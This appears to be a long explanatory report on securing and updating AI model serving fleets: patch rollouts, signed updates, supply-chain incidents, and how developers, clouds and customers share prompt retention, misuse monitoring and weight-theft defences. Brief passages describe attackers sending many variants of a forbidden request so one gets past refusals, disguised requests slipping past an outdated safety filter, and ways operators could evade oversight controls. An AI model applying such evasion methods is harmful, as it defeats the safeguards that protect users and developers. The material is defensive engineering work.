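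Risk depends on how easy unpatched servers are to attack, as well as on exposure. Suppose, as an illustration, that the daily chance of a break-in is 0.1% for an unpatched cloud server that thousands of customers can use, 0.01% for one at a connected site and 0.001% for one at a disconnected site. The expected number of break-ins is then 1.4 in the cloud, 0.34 at connected sites and 0.03 at disconnected sites. The cloud has the least exposure, at 19% of the total server-days, but 79% of the expected break-ins, so it makes sense to patch it first.

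Temporary measures also reduce risk without changing exposure. If the developer isolates all 240 servers at connected sites on the first day, they still count as unpatched for two weeks, even though far fewer people can attack them. Reporting only server-days would leave out this reduction in risk. Readers also couldn't tell how long the remaining servers had been waiting if a report gave only the percentage patched.

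Break-ins also differ in how much harm they do. Stolen prompts mainly affect the customers who used that server, so each patched server protects more people. But every server holds the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. If the developer patches every server except the four at the bank, most customers' prompts are safe from the flaw, but anyone who breaks into one of those four can still steal the weights.

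## Delivering updates and reversing them

A patch protects a server only once the server is running it. But the system that delivers patches can install software on every machine in the fleet, so a faulty or malicious update can do more harm than the flaw it was supposed to fix. The developer therefore has to limit who can send updates and how fast they spread, and be able to reverse them.

### From build to confirmation

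Suppose the developer of the invented fleet has fixed a flaw in engine 4.2 and calls the new release 4.3. It might deliver the release like this:

1. The developer compiles 4.3 on a clean machine and tests it on each type of hardware, including with the probe prompts.
2. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix approves the release, and the developer signs it.
3. Each site downloads the files, checks the signature and stores them without running them yet.
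4. A canary group of ten servers installs 4.3. The router stops sending each server new requests and lets it finish its current ones, and the server then restarts with the new engine.
5. Engineers compare the canary servers' errors, speed and probe results with those of similar servers that ran 4.2 during the same hours.
6. If the results are as good, the developer extends the update to larger groups, with a pause and another comparison after each.
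7. Each server reports the version that its running engine gives, ideally with a new attestation report. Servers that have not reported stay on a list until someone deals with them.

The comparison in step 5 needs server measurements from the same hours because traffic changes during the day. It also needs complete data, so missing measurements should stop a rollout just as errors do. An update can itself break the monitoring. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud connected release notes* (2026) list a known issue in versions 1.13.0 and 1.13.1, in which a faulty configuration stops measurements from customers' virtual machines from reaching the monitoring service.

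If seven of the ten canary servers are in the cloud, each in a different region, the cloud part of the rollout might follow this schedule:

| Time since the start | Cloud servers running 4.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 hours | 7 |
| 4 to 12 hours | 77, after adding one whole region |
| 12 to 24 hours | 350 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 700 |

If a fault appears only after a server has run for six hours, the first alarms go off when 77 cloud servers (11%) have the update. Software should then halt the rollout without waiting for an engineer. When a telemetry service brought down OpenAI's clusters in December 2024, the rollout continued for seven minutes after the first alarm.

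### What ten canary servers can reveal

If each of the ten canary servers handles one request a second, together they handle 36,000 requests in an hour. A fault that affects one request in 500 would appear about 72 times. If version 4.2 already failed on one request in 1,000, engineers would expect 36 failures in that hour and see about 108, which is far more than chance would explain. But a fault that affects one request in 100,000 has a 70% chance of not appearing in that hour.

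These figures assume that the fault can occur on the canary servers. Suppose it occurs only on an older type of GPU, which 50 of the 1,000 servers have. If the developer picks ten servers at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them has that GPU, in which case the expected number of failures falls from 72 to zero. If the developer deliberately includes one server with that GPU, about seven of its 3,600 requests in the hour will fail, and the chance of no failures is less than 0.1%. Averaged over all ten servers, the failure rate is only one in 5,000, so engineers again need separate results for each hardware type.

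The canary group needs every kind of site for the same reason. An update that downloads a file from a new web address may work in every cloud region and fail at the bank, whose firewall blocks unapproved addresses. Two of the remaining three canary servers could therefore be at connected customer sites, and the third in a room without internet access, where the developer imitates a disconnected site. A real one would take too long to send back its results.

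Canary tests take longer at sites with little traffic. If the bank's canary server receives one request a minute, the test must run for about 25 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 500. The bank may also object to receiving updates first. The developer can instead install an identical server in its own building, though that server will not be behind the bank's firewall or receive prompts from the bank's employees.

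Some faults take weeks to appear. In May 2026, Google fixed a slow memory leak that had made machines unresponsive after running for a long time. If a new engine leaks 2 gigabytes a day on a server with 60 gigabytes free, it fails after 30 days, which is longer than any reasonable canary period. For an urgent security fix, the developer has to finish the rollout anyway and keep watching memory use afterwards.

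### Separate signing roles and expiry dates

A server can check an update's signature before installing it. But if the developer signs everything with one key, a thief who copies that key can sign malicious software for the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), a free specification, divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the developer keeps the key | Expires after |
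|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline, split among five people, three of whom must sign | 1 year |
| Targets | The list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes | Offline, with two signatures needed | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current list of files | On the release server | 1 week |
| Timestamp | A short notice of which snapshot is the latest | On the release server | 1 day |

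The developer installs the first root list with the server's software. To get an update, the server downloads the timestamp, the snapshot, the list of files and then the file itself. It checks the signature, version number and expiry date of each list, then compares the file with the hash in the list. It rejects any list with a lower version number than the one it already has. Without this check, an attacker could send an old list that has genuine signatures but includes software with known flaws.

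An attacker who controls only the network can't forge anything, but can block new releases. After a day the timestamp expires, and the model server can raise an alarm. If the attacker breaks into the release server and steals the snapshot and timestamp keys, the model servers still reject a malicious engine, because the attacker can't sign the list of files. The attacker could hide new releases for longer, but only until the old list of files expires. The people with the root keys can replace the stolen keys.

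Disconnected sites need longer expiry dates. If a portable drive takes four days to arrive, a one-day timestamp expires before anyone plugs the drive in. If deliveries are three months apart, the developer could sign timestamps for these sites that last 100 days, and the targets list must last as long. Someone who intercepted the drives could then keep a site on old software for up to 100 days before an expired timestamp revealed it. Expiry also depends on the server's clock, which an operator may be able to set back.

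Weights need signatures as well. Developers usually split a large model's weights into many files and store its settings and vocabulary in others. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, offers a free tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. If someone replaces a file, the signature check fails. Each approved format needs its own signature, just as it needs its own hash in the inventory. The signature identifies the publisher and shows that the files have not changed since they were signed, but it does not show that the model works well.

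### Moving a terabyte of weights

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which take about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the customer lets the developer use only half the link's capacity, both times double.

A site with a 100-megabit link and a five-hour maintenance window each week would need five windows just to receive the files. The developer has several ways around this:

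| Method | Time at 100 megabits a second | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy during maintenance | 22 hours | Uses up the window |
| Partial update, if 5% of the data changed | 1.1 hours | The site needs the exact old files |
| Full copy downloaded in advance | 22 hours, before the window | Needs disk space for a second copy |
| Physical drive | About two days by courier, whatever the link | Someone has to carry, receive and check it |

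A full copy is the simplest to verify, because the site only has to check the files against the signed list. A partial update sends only the pieces that differ, and the site combines them with its old files. The site should then hash the complete result, since a mistake in combining them could produce a model nobody has tested. Partial updates work well when the developer has changed a small adapter or a safety filter. They may save little after further training, which can slightly change almost every weight.

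Downloading in advance is usually best for connected sites. The download can run slowly for several days while the old model keeps answering, so the maintenance window only has to cover the restart. The new weights can stay encrypted until the developer releases their key on the day of the update. Each site should download one copy and pass it between its own servers. Across the invented fleet's 60 connected sites, this reduces internet downloads from 240 terabytes to 60. At the bank, a 10-gigabit-per-second local network can copy the terabyte to each additional server in about 13 minutes.

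Sending a terabyte on a drive by two-day courier is equivalent to an average transfer rate of 46 megabits a second. This is faster than downloading it over any slower link, even without interruptions, and it is the only option at most disconnected sites. The developer should encrypt the drive in case someone loses it. The site should scan it and check the signatures before connecting it to a model server.

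The developer should also deliver engine fixes separately from weights. A 10-gigabyte engine container takes 13 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. If the developer packages it with a new model, an urgent security fix takes most of a day to arrive.

### Two partitions on edge devices

A technician can repair a server that fails to start after an update, but visiting 20,000 edge devices is impractical. Many phones and other devices therefore keep two copies of the system on separate storage partitions. A device running from partition A writes the new version to partition B, checks the signature, and restarts from B. If B fails to start after, say, three attempts, the device automatically goes back to A.

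The device also needs a test of whether B works. If the test checks only that the system has started, a device with a damaged model passes and gives bad answers from then on. The new version should mark itself as working only after it has loaded the model and answered a few probe prompts correctly.

Keeping the old version of a 4-gigabyte model alongside the new one can take another 4 gigabytes of storage, which a phone's owner may notice. An app's maker can keep both versions of the program but only the new model, but then it has to download the old model again to reverse a bad update. It also has to prevent the old program from loading the new model, unless it has tested the two together.

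Staged delivery also limits how many devices a faulty release can disable. Suppose a release permanently disables 0.5% of devices. If the developer sends it to 200 randomly chosen devices first, it would expect one failure, which is easy to mistake for a device that its owner has switched off. It would expect ten failures in a second group of 2,000. Sending the release to all 20,000 devices at once would disable about 100.

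### Reversing an update without restoring a flaw

Reinstalling the previous version is often the quickest way to deal with a bad update, so servers should keep the old files until the rollout is over. The developer should also test the reversal beforehand, because the old engine may be unable to read the settings if the new one converted them to a new format when it started.

Reversing an update conflicts with security when the old version has a serious flaw. If servers accept any version the developer ever signed, an attacker can install the old one and exploit the flaw. Accepting only newer versions prevents this, but then the developer can't go back when an update fails.

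One solution is to give each release a security number as well as a version number. The developer raises the security number only when a release fixes a serious flaw, and each server rejects releases below its current minimum. Suppose the invented developer's next two releases go badly:

| Release | What it contains | Security number |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | A serious flaw | 6 |
| 4.2 | The fix for that flaw | 7 |
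| 4.3 | New features that cause crashes | 7 |
| 4.4 | The fix for a second serious flaw, and a change that makes answers worse | 8 |

A server can go from 4.3 back to 4.2 because they have the same number, but not to 4.1. Once the minimum is 8, it can't go from 4.4 back to 4.3. To undo 4.4, the developer has to publish 4.5, which contains only the code of 4.2 and the fix for the second flaw, and give it the number 8. If the developer prepares and tests this fallback alongside 4.4, nobody has to write it during an outage. It also helps to release security fixes separately from new features.

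The developer has to decide when to raise the minimum version. If a server raises the minimum as soon as it installs 4.4, it cannot go back even if 4.4 crashes at once. Android phones can therefore wait until the new system has started successfully. A fleet can wait until its canary group has passed, but this gives an attacker a few more hours or days to reinstall the flawed version.

Edge devices often store the minimum allowed version in a hardware counter that can only go up, so setting it too high can't be undone. If a server needs a key from the developer, the developer can similarly block an old version by removing it from the attestation checker's approved list, and can reverse this by adding it back.

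Sometimes returning to a vulnerable version is the right choice. If 4.4 gives hospitals wrong drug doses and the flaw in 4.3 is in video processing, the developer could restore 4.3 with video turned off while it prepares 4.5. This is only possible if the minimum allowed version hasn't yet risen above 4.3, or if the developer can authorise a short-lived exception for particular servers.

### Google's update terms for connected sites

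Google Cloud's *Support for Distributed Cloud connected* gives the update terms for the product's firmware, operating system and Kubernetes software, which run underneath Gemini. It lists releases 1.11, 1.12 and 1.13 as supported. The latest version in the release notes is 1.13.1, from 12 August 2026.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Maintenance windows | At least three, with a total length of at least 15 hours |
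| Installing a new release | Advised within 45 days |
| Falling behind | The customer must install releases in order and cannot skip any |
| Fixing flaws | High-rated within 30 days, moderate within 90, low within 180 |
| Length of support | 12 months, or until two more minor releases are out, whichever is later |
| Critical flaw in an unsupported release | Google may disconnect the installation, shut it down or force an update |

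Google can take the last measure only if it determines that the flaw threatens its own infrastructure or the customer's, but it makes that decision alone. It may also install emergency fixes on supported releases and automatically update an installation in the month before support ends.

In its availability guidance, which is stricter, Google Cloud describes updates as mandatory and says they begin 48 hours after being announced for customers who have set a maintenance window. It allows only one window per cluster, of at least five hours. A weekly five-hour window would provide 15 hours over three weeks, which may be how this limit fits with the requirement for three windows. Customers would need Google to confirm this before relying on it.

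The frequency of the window matters most to a customer who has fallen behind. If each release takes the full 15 hours, it needs three five-hour windows, so catching up on two releases takes six weeks with weekly windows and six days with daily ones. An unfinished update pauses when the window closes and resumes in the next one, but a failed update stops until Google Support repairs it. Pausing can also leave a site with a mixture of versions, as Google Cloud's *Configure maintenance windows and exclusions* warns for GKE, its Kubernetes service in the cloud. An inventory should therefore record each machine's version as well as the cluster's.

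A flaw can remain unpatched for a long time even if both sides keep to these terms. If Google takes 30 days to fix a high-rated flaw and the customer takes 45 to install the fix, servers are exposed for 75 days. For the 240 servers at the invented fleet's connected sites, that would be 18,000 server-days of exposure, compared with 3,360 if the developer patches them in 14 days. Google can often be faster, since an urgent fix typically takes three days to test.

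Customers have some reason not to update immediately. Google's release notes describe upgrades after which the system blocked some virtual machines' network traffic, and others during which virtual machines restarted unexpectedly. Another fault broke virtual machines that customers imported after upgrading. Google announced a fix for it in version 1.12.1 on 11 May 2026, then listed it as a known issue in version 1.13.0 the next day. A customer who moved from 1.12.1 to 1.13.0 would have got the fault back. Google maintains several releases in parallel, so a higher-numbered version may lack a fix made in a lower-numbered one.

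Google updates the machines in a cluster in stages, and the customer can choose how many go down at once. The bank could update one of its four servers at a time and keep three-quarters of its capacity. A site with a single Gemini server loses the service during the restart.

### Poisoned LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM is a gateway that stores keys for many model providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

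The packages searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Anyone who installed either version had to replace every credential on the machine.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. They name three causes. LiteLLM's build system always took the latest version of Trivy, which the attackers had compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that published releases. That environment also contained long-lived publishing passwords, which the attackers apparently stole and used to upload their packages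 directly to PyPI.

The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. LiteLLM's developer later checked older releases by comparing each published package with the source. Customers who used the official container were safe because it pinned its components to specific versions. Other companies could be affected without choosing LiteLLM, if another program they installed brought in the latest version.

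The public warning was not reliable either. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, says the owner's account closed the GitHub discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account. Developers therefore need sources of warnings other than the affected project.

LiteLLM has since separated its build steps and begun signing its containers. Signing helps only if a compromised build step can't access the signing key and the recipient checks the signature. If each file had required approval with an offline key, as in TUF, the attackers could not have succeeded with the stolen publishing passwords alone.

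Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages, which were gone within six hours. But a company that waits a week for every update will still be vulnerable if attackers start using a flaw on the fourth day, as they did with ServiceNow. A sensible rule is to wait by default but install urgent fixes sooner, after comparing the package with its source.

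### Ollama's missing check

Ollama's Windows updater, in which Striga found two flaws, called a signature-checking function before installing anything, but the function always reported success. CERT Polska (2026) warned that the program also installs updates silently, so a user would not notice a malicious one. The macOS version did check signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*.

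A second flaw made the attack last longer. The updater used text from the server's reply to decide where to save the download, so an attacker could place a program in a folder whose programs Windows runs at every login. A cleanup step would normally have removed the unsigned file, but it never ran because the signature check had reported no error.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker would have to control what the updater downloads by breaking into Ollama's update servers, changing settings on the victim's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. None of these is easy, but signatures are meant to protect users when an attacker succeeds at one of them.

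Ollama 0.23.0 came out in early May 2026 without a fix for the flaw. The maintainers added a fix to the source code on 11 May, but Hartmann (2026) noted in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* that no release contained it yet. Most users will still have the flaw until a release includes the fix.

Reading a list of the updater's functions would not have revealed this problem. Testing with genuine updates would not have revealed it either, because they install correctly whether or not the problem exists. For each operating system, a developer should regularly send a test machine an update with an invalid signature, an expired list, and an old release with a valid signature, and confirm that the machine rejects each one.

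### CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers' computers a small data file to help detect new attacks. The software expected 20 values, but the file made it look for a 21st, so it read memory outside the permitted area and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, including those of airlines and hospitals.

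CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. About a week passed before 97% of the computers were back online.

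Many customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software to avoid new bugs, but that choice did not apply to data files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. Its checking program had approved the faulty file because the program was also built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply 21 values. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, giving it a reason to stop the release. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

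Model servers have similar files, such as blocklists for safety filters, routing tables and the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Engineers may want to change these within minutes, for example to block a new kind of attack. They should still send each change to a canary group first, even if only for ten minutes. The engine should also keep the last working copy of each file and return to that copy if it crashes while reading a new one.

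## Dividing access and duties among developers, cloud companies and customers

A developer can build and sign an update, but at a customer site, the customer must also allow a maintenance window, and a cloud company often has to install the software. Each of the three has good reasons to limit what the others can do on the machine.

### What each party fears

The developer worries most about its weights. A thief needs only one copy, so a customer that postpones a security fix for a month to avoid an outage endangers a model that every other customer also uses. The developer also worries about misuse that it cannot see. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 92%. Someone who checked each request separately would see mostly ordinary refusals.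 Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as one reason the company keeps prompts to its strongest models for 30 days.

The customer's prompts may describe clients' accounts or an unannounced merger. Letting another company's staff read them may break the customer's legal duties even if nothing leaks. The customer can also lose the service suddenly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 is available again, but a bank that had built its customer service on it could not have prevented the interruption.

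Terms can change quickly too. In April 2026, AWS promised that nobody would read prompts on Bedrock. By June, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic, and the security firm Securosis argued that this removed the main reason to buy Claude through Bedrock. AWS now keeps and reviews those prompts itself. A customer whose software works with only one model has to accept each change or rebuild the software.

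The cloud company worries about letting outsiders into its systems, because a developer with administrator access would be working close to other customers' data. The developer's software is also a risk. Microsoft treats hosted models as untrusted programs, partly because someone could hide malware in one. Victims of an attack may also blame the cloud company for ignoring warning signs in prompts, even if it had promised not to look for misuse. But reading prompts would weaken its promise of privacy.

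### Who holds the prompts on partner clouds

The table compares default terms. Customers with negotiated contracts may have different ones.

| Model and cloud | Who stores prompts and answers | Who checks for misuse | Does the developer get content? | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS software and staff | No | AWS |
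| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS software | No | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Google's and Anthropic's documents conflict | Google |
| OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Google and OpenAI | OpenAI's automated tools may analyse it | Google |
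| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google, suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google | Google is the developer | Google |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, at least 30 days, up to two years if flagged | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic, for breaches of its usage policy |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, some flagged traffic | Microsoft software and staff | No | Microsoft |

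The last row is based on terms from May 2026, which predate GPT-6 Astra. Astra has since become available to all Foundry customers, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so customers should check whether stricter terms apply to it.

The company that handles a customer's data can differ between services sold through the same cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names AWS as the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) for Bedrock, but Anthropic for Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud likewise sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude even when the servers belong to Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the Fable models only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

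Where a service processes data can prevent a customer from using it. Foundry customers can keep Claude's processing within the United States for some models, but there is no equivalent European option. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of its data arrangements, though one anonymous comment is weak evidence of how many banks object.

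The documents sometimes contradict each other. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Google's page may still have wording from June, when AWS had a similar rule. Google Cloud also promises to store Advanced AI logs in the region the customer selected, but its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says the logs for OpenAI's models are stored in the United States. Before it sends a prompt, a European bank should get written answers about whether Anthropic will receive its data and where the logs for OpenAI's models will be stored.

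AWS's own pages differ on when its staff may review customers' requests. AWS tells Fable customers that staff may review any request, while *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that software has flagged. AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the customer's account, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply. If that address belongs to an employee who has left, a bank that did nothing wrong could lose access to the model because nobody read the message.

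Gemini is also available outside Google's cloud. Oracle's *Use Google Gemini 2.5 in OCI Generative AI* (2025) announces three Gemini models on Oracle's cloud but does not explain who keeps prompts or checks for misuse, so a customer would need to find those terms in the contract.

### Stricter terms for the strongest models

Zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts or answers after the model replies, used to be common for sensitive work. For its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic now allows this only by special approval. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos; Mythos is available only to approved partners. The retention rule applies on every cloud that offers these models. Microsoft balked at it, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

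Google applies a strict category, "Advanced AI", to Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's flagship models. It has milder terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts for 30 days, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and Google's staff may not read them if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. To get zero retention for an OpenAI flagship model on Google Cloud, a customer needs separate approval from OpenAI, even if OpenAI has already approved zero retention for the customer on its own API.

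Both developers are working on ways to detect patterns of misuse without holding customers' prompts. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, will let customers keep the monitoring data in storage they control. In the meantime, AWS offers eligible customers zero retention until 31 December 2026.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, would work like this:

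1. The customer keeps prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer controls.
2. Automated software analyses related conversations together.
3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act, and the customer can choose to send it the conversations as part of an appeal.

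OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised a technical paper and a first rollout in September. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception to zero data retention, because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

False alarms are harder to deal with when OpenAI receives only alerts and can't read the prompts behind them. Suppose 100 of a million projects are malicious, and the software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 malicious projects and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of alerts would be correct. A reviewer who could read the prompts might clear most of the innocent projects in minutes. Without the prompts, OpenAI would have to question about 12 customers to find one attacker, or suspend some of them without knowing what they had done.

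A dishonest customer could also delete or edit conversations before the software analysed them. OpenAI could keep a hash of each conversation when the model answers, which would reveal later changes but not the content. The customer could still invent an innocent explanation for what it had asked.

### What a developer's safety framework requires of a host

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe the protections they will apply as their models become more capable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to document how models that needed its third level of security would meet that standard even in a partner's cloud environment with different safeguards. But the standard did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so a partner could meet it and still be unable to stop a skilled, dishonest administrator. Anthropic has since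 replaced that version, so a host should ask which requirements apply now.

A framework binds only the developer that adopts it. If it requires background checks for everyone who can reach the weights, a bank that hosts the model has no duty to carry them out unless its contract includes the same requirement. The contract also needs to specify what happens when the developer revises the framework, since the bank may be unwilling to rebuild its server room for each new version.

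*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, gives the most widely used description of the threat of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and physical access, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The third level is the first to cover insiders, alongside organised cybercriminals. The two higher levels cover the intelligence services of capable states, which can combine a recruited insider with technical attacks. RAND advises developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access.

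Serving a model at customer sites gives more people privileged access. Suppose five people at each of the invented fleet's 85 locations have such access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else do so. With 425 people, the chance of at least one theft is about 4% a year, compared with 0.5% if the fleet used only its ten cloud regions. The individual risk is a guess, but the eightfold difference depends mainly on the number of people. The estimate also treats everyone as equally dangerous, although a bank's technician may be able to defeat a confidential virtual machine by attacking the hardware, which a cloud administrator working remotely cannot do.

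### A responsibility table for the bank

AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes security as a duty that AWS and the customer share. A two-way division leaves gaps when a developer is also involved. The table below shows one workable arrangement for the bank in the invented fleet, assuming the bank owns the hardware, a cloud company manages it remotely and the developer supplies the model.

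| Item | Who does the work | What the others owe | How they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The bank replaces failed parts | The cloud company reports faults | Serial numbers and a new attestation after each repair |
| Firmware | The cloud company installs it | The bank allows a maintenance window | Version in the attestation report |
| Engine | The cloud company installs the developer's signed release | The developer states how urgent each fix is | Attestation and probe prompts |
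| Weights | The developer supplies them and controls the key | The bank restricts entry to the server room | Hash of the weights and a record of each key release |
| Safety filter | The developer writes it, and the cloud company installs it within 48 hours | The bank reports harmless requests that the filter blocks | A test request that only the newest version blocks |
| Logs | The bank keeps prompts, and the cloud company keeps machine logs | The developer specifies which totals it needs | The engine's request count against the filter's |
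| Misuse | The bank investigates flagged prompts | The developer supplies detection rules and follows up alerts | Alerts that the bank has left open |
| Incident notice | Whoever discovers the incident tells the other two within 24 hours | Each keeps someone on call | A rehearsal twice a year |

In this arrangement, the bank investigates misuse because it has the prompts and knows its employees' jobs. But it may be investigating itself, so the developer should receive the category and severity of each alert directly from the monitoring software. The bank then can't discard an embarrassing alert without the developer knowing.

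The contract needs to define which incidents require notice, as well as set a deadline for giving it. The bank might leave a broken seal on a server to its building staff, while the developer would want to know within the hour. A short list of examples, such as a missing disk, an unknown hash or a login that nobody recognises, is more useful than the phrase "material security event".

### A safety filter that nobody updates

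The row for the safety filter prevents confusion over who installs updates. In October, the bank's inventory record listed version 12 as both the approved and the observed filter. Suppose the developer releases version 13 a week later to block a new way of disguising dangerous requests, and the contract doesn't say who installs it.

The developer assumes that the cloud company will install the filter, because it installs everything else. The cloud company updates firmware and engines but regards the filter as part of the model, and therefore as the developer's responsibility. The bank has bought a managed service and assumes that it includes the filter. Some cloud services let customers configure their own filters, so the cloud company could reasonably believe that the bank wants to control this one.

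Nobody changes the approved version in the inventory from 12 to 13, so the automatic comparison keeps finding a match, and every dashboard is still green twelve weeks later. Suppose someone with a stolen employee account sends 50 disguised requests a week over that period, or 600 in total. If version 12 blocks 60% of them and version 13 would have blocked 99%, then 240 get through instead of six.

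Naming the cloud company as installer fixes most of this. The developer should also update the approved version in the inventory the day it releases the filter, so that an outdated server shows up as a mismatch. It should then send each site a harmless test request that version 13 blocks and version 12 does not. The test would catch a cloud company that copied the new file but forgot to restart the filter.

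The bank may want to test a new filter first, because one that blocks too much could stop its staff from discussing fraud cases. The contract can let the bank delay installation for up to five days. After that, the cloud company installs the filter unless the developer agrees to an extension.

### Inspections, shared approval and technical limits

A contract can give the developer the right to enter a customer's server room, compare serial numbers and read the access records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks' contracts with suppliers of technology that supports critical functions to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. A developer whose model runs on a bank's own servers would need similar rights over the bank.

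Inspections find lasting evidence, such as a broken seal or an extra cable, more easily than brief misconduct. If the bank ran altered software on 30 days of the year, four unannounced visits on random days would have a 29% chance of coinciding with at least one of those days. Copying decrypted weights over a fast local network takes only minutes, so an inspector would almost certainly miss it. A dishonest operator could also keep inspectors at reception while someone restored the approved software. The right to inspect may be valuable mainly because a refusal gives the developer grounds to stop the service before proving a theft.

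Requiring two parties to approve privileged commands makes secret changes harder. An engineer at the cloud company who wants to run such a command sends it to the developer, and the server runs it only if both have signed it. The developer should approve the exact command, because a description such as "maintenance on server 3" could cover many different commands.

Some companies use a version of this internally. Microsoft staff need a team manager's approval to read prompts that the company's software has flagged. This restrains individual employees, but the manager also works for Microsoft, so a customer that distrusts the company needs an outside approver. Anthropic limits reading to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log they cannot alter.

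A dishonest operator could disguise a harmful command as a routine one, especially if the approver reviews dozens of requests a day and rarely refuses. It could also bribe the approver, or wait for an emergency, when commands can run without approval. Emergency access is necessary because engineers may need to act at night when the other company doesn't answer, but it should expire after perhaps an hour and alert all three parties. The operator could also bypass the command system by attacking the hardware.

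Technical limits restrict the operator even when nobody is watching. The server's software can leave out remote login, so that an administrator can install signed releases and restart the machine but cannot open its files. It can also limit how fast data leaves. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 160 kilobits of text a second. An outgoing limit of 1 megabit a second would let it answer normally, but stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 93 days. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its models in May 2025, it described both a limit on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights.

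The limit has to run inside the attested software, because the bank controls the network equipment outside it. Even then, an intruder who controlled all four of the bank's servers could take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in 23 days. An operator could also remove a disk and copy the encrypted weights in hours, then try to extract the key with a physical attack. These measures also don't stop an operator from using the model harmfully through its normal interface, or from refusing to install updates until the developer withholds the key.

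For the bank, technical limits should come first, because they work between inspectors' visits and do not depend on an approver's attention. Shared approval can then cover the few commands that remain, and inspectors can focus on the seals and cables that software cannot check.

### Location checks and shutdown functions in chips

A developer or a government could go further and have the chip report where it is or stop working on command. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of export-controlled AI chips to add a way of verifying the chips' location. Supporters want to detect chips that smugglers have taken to countries such as China.

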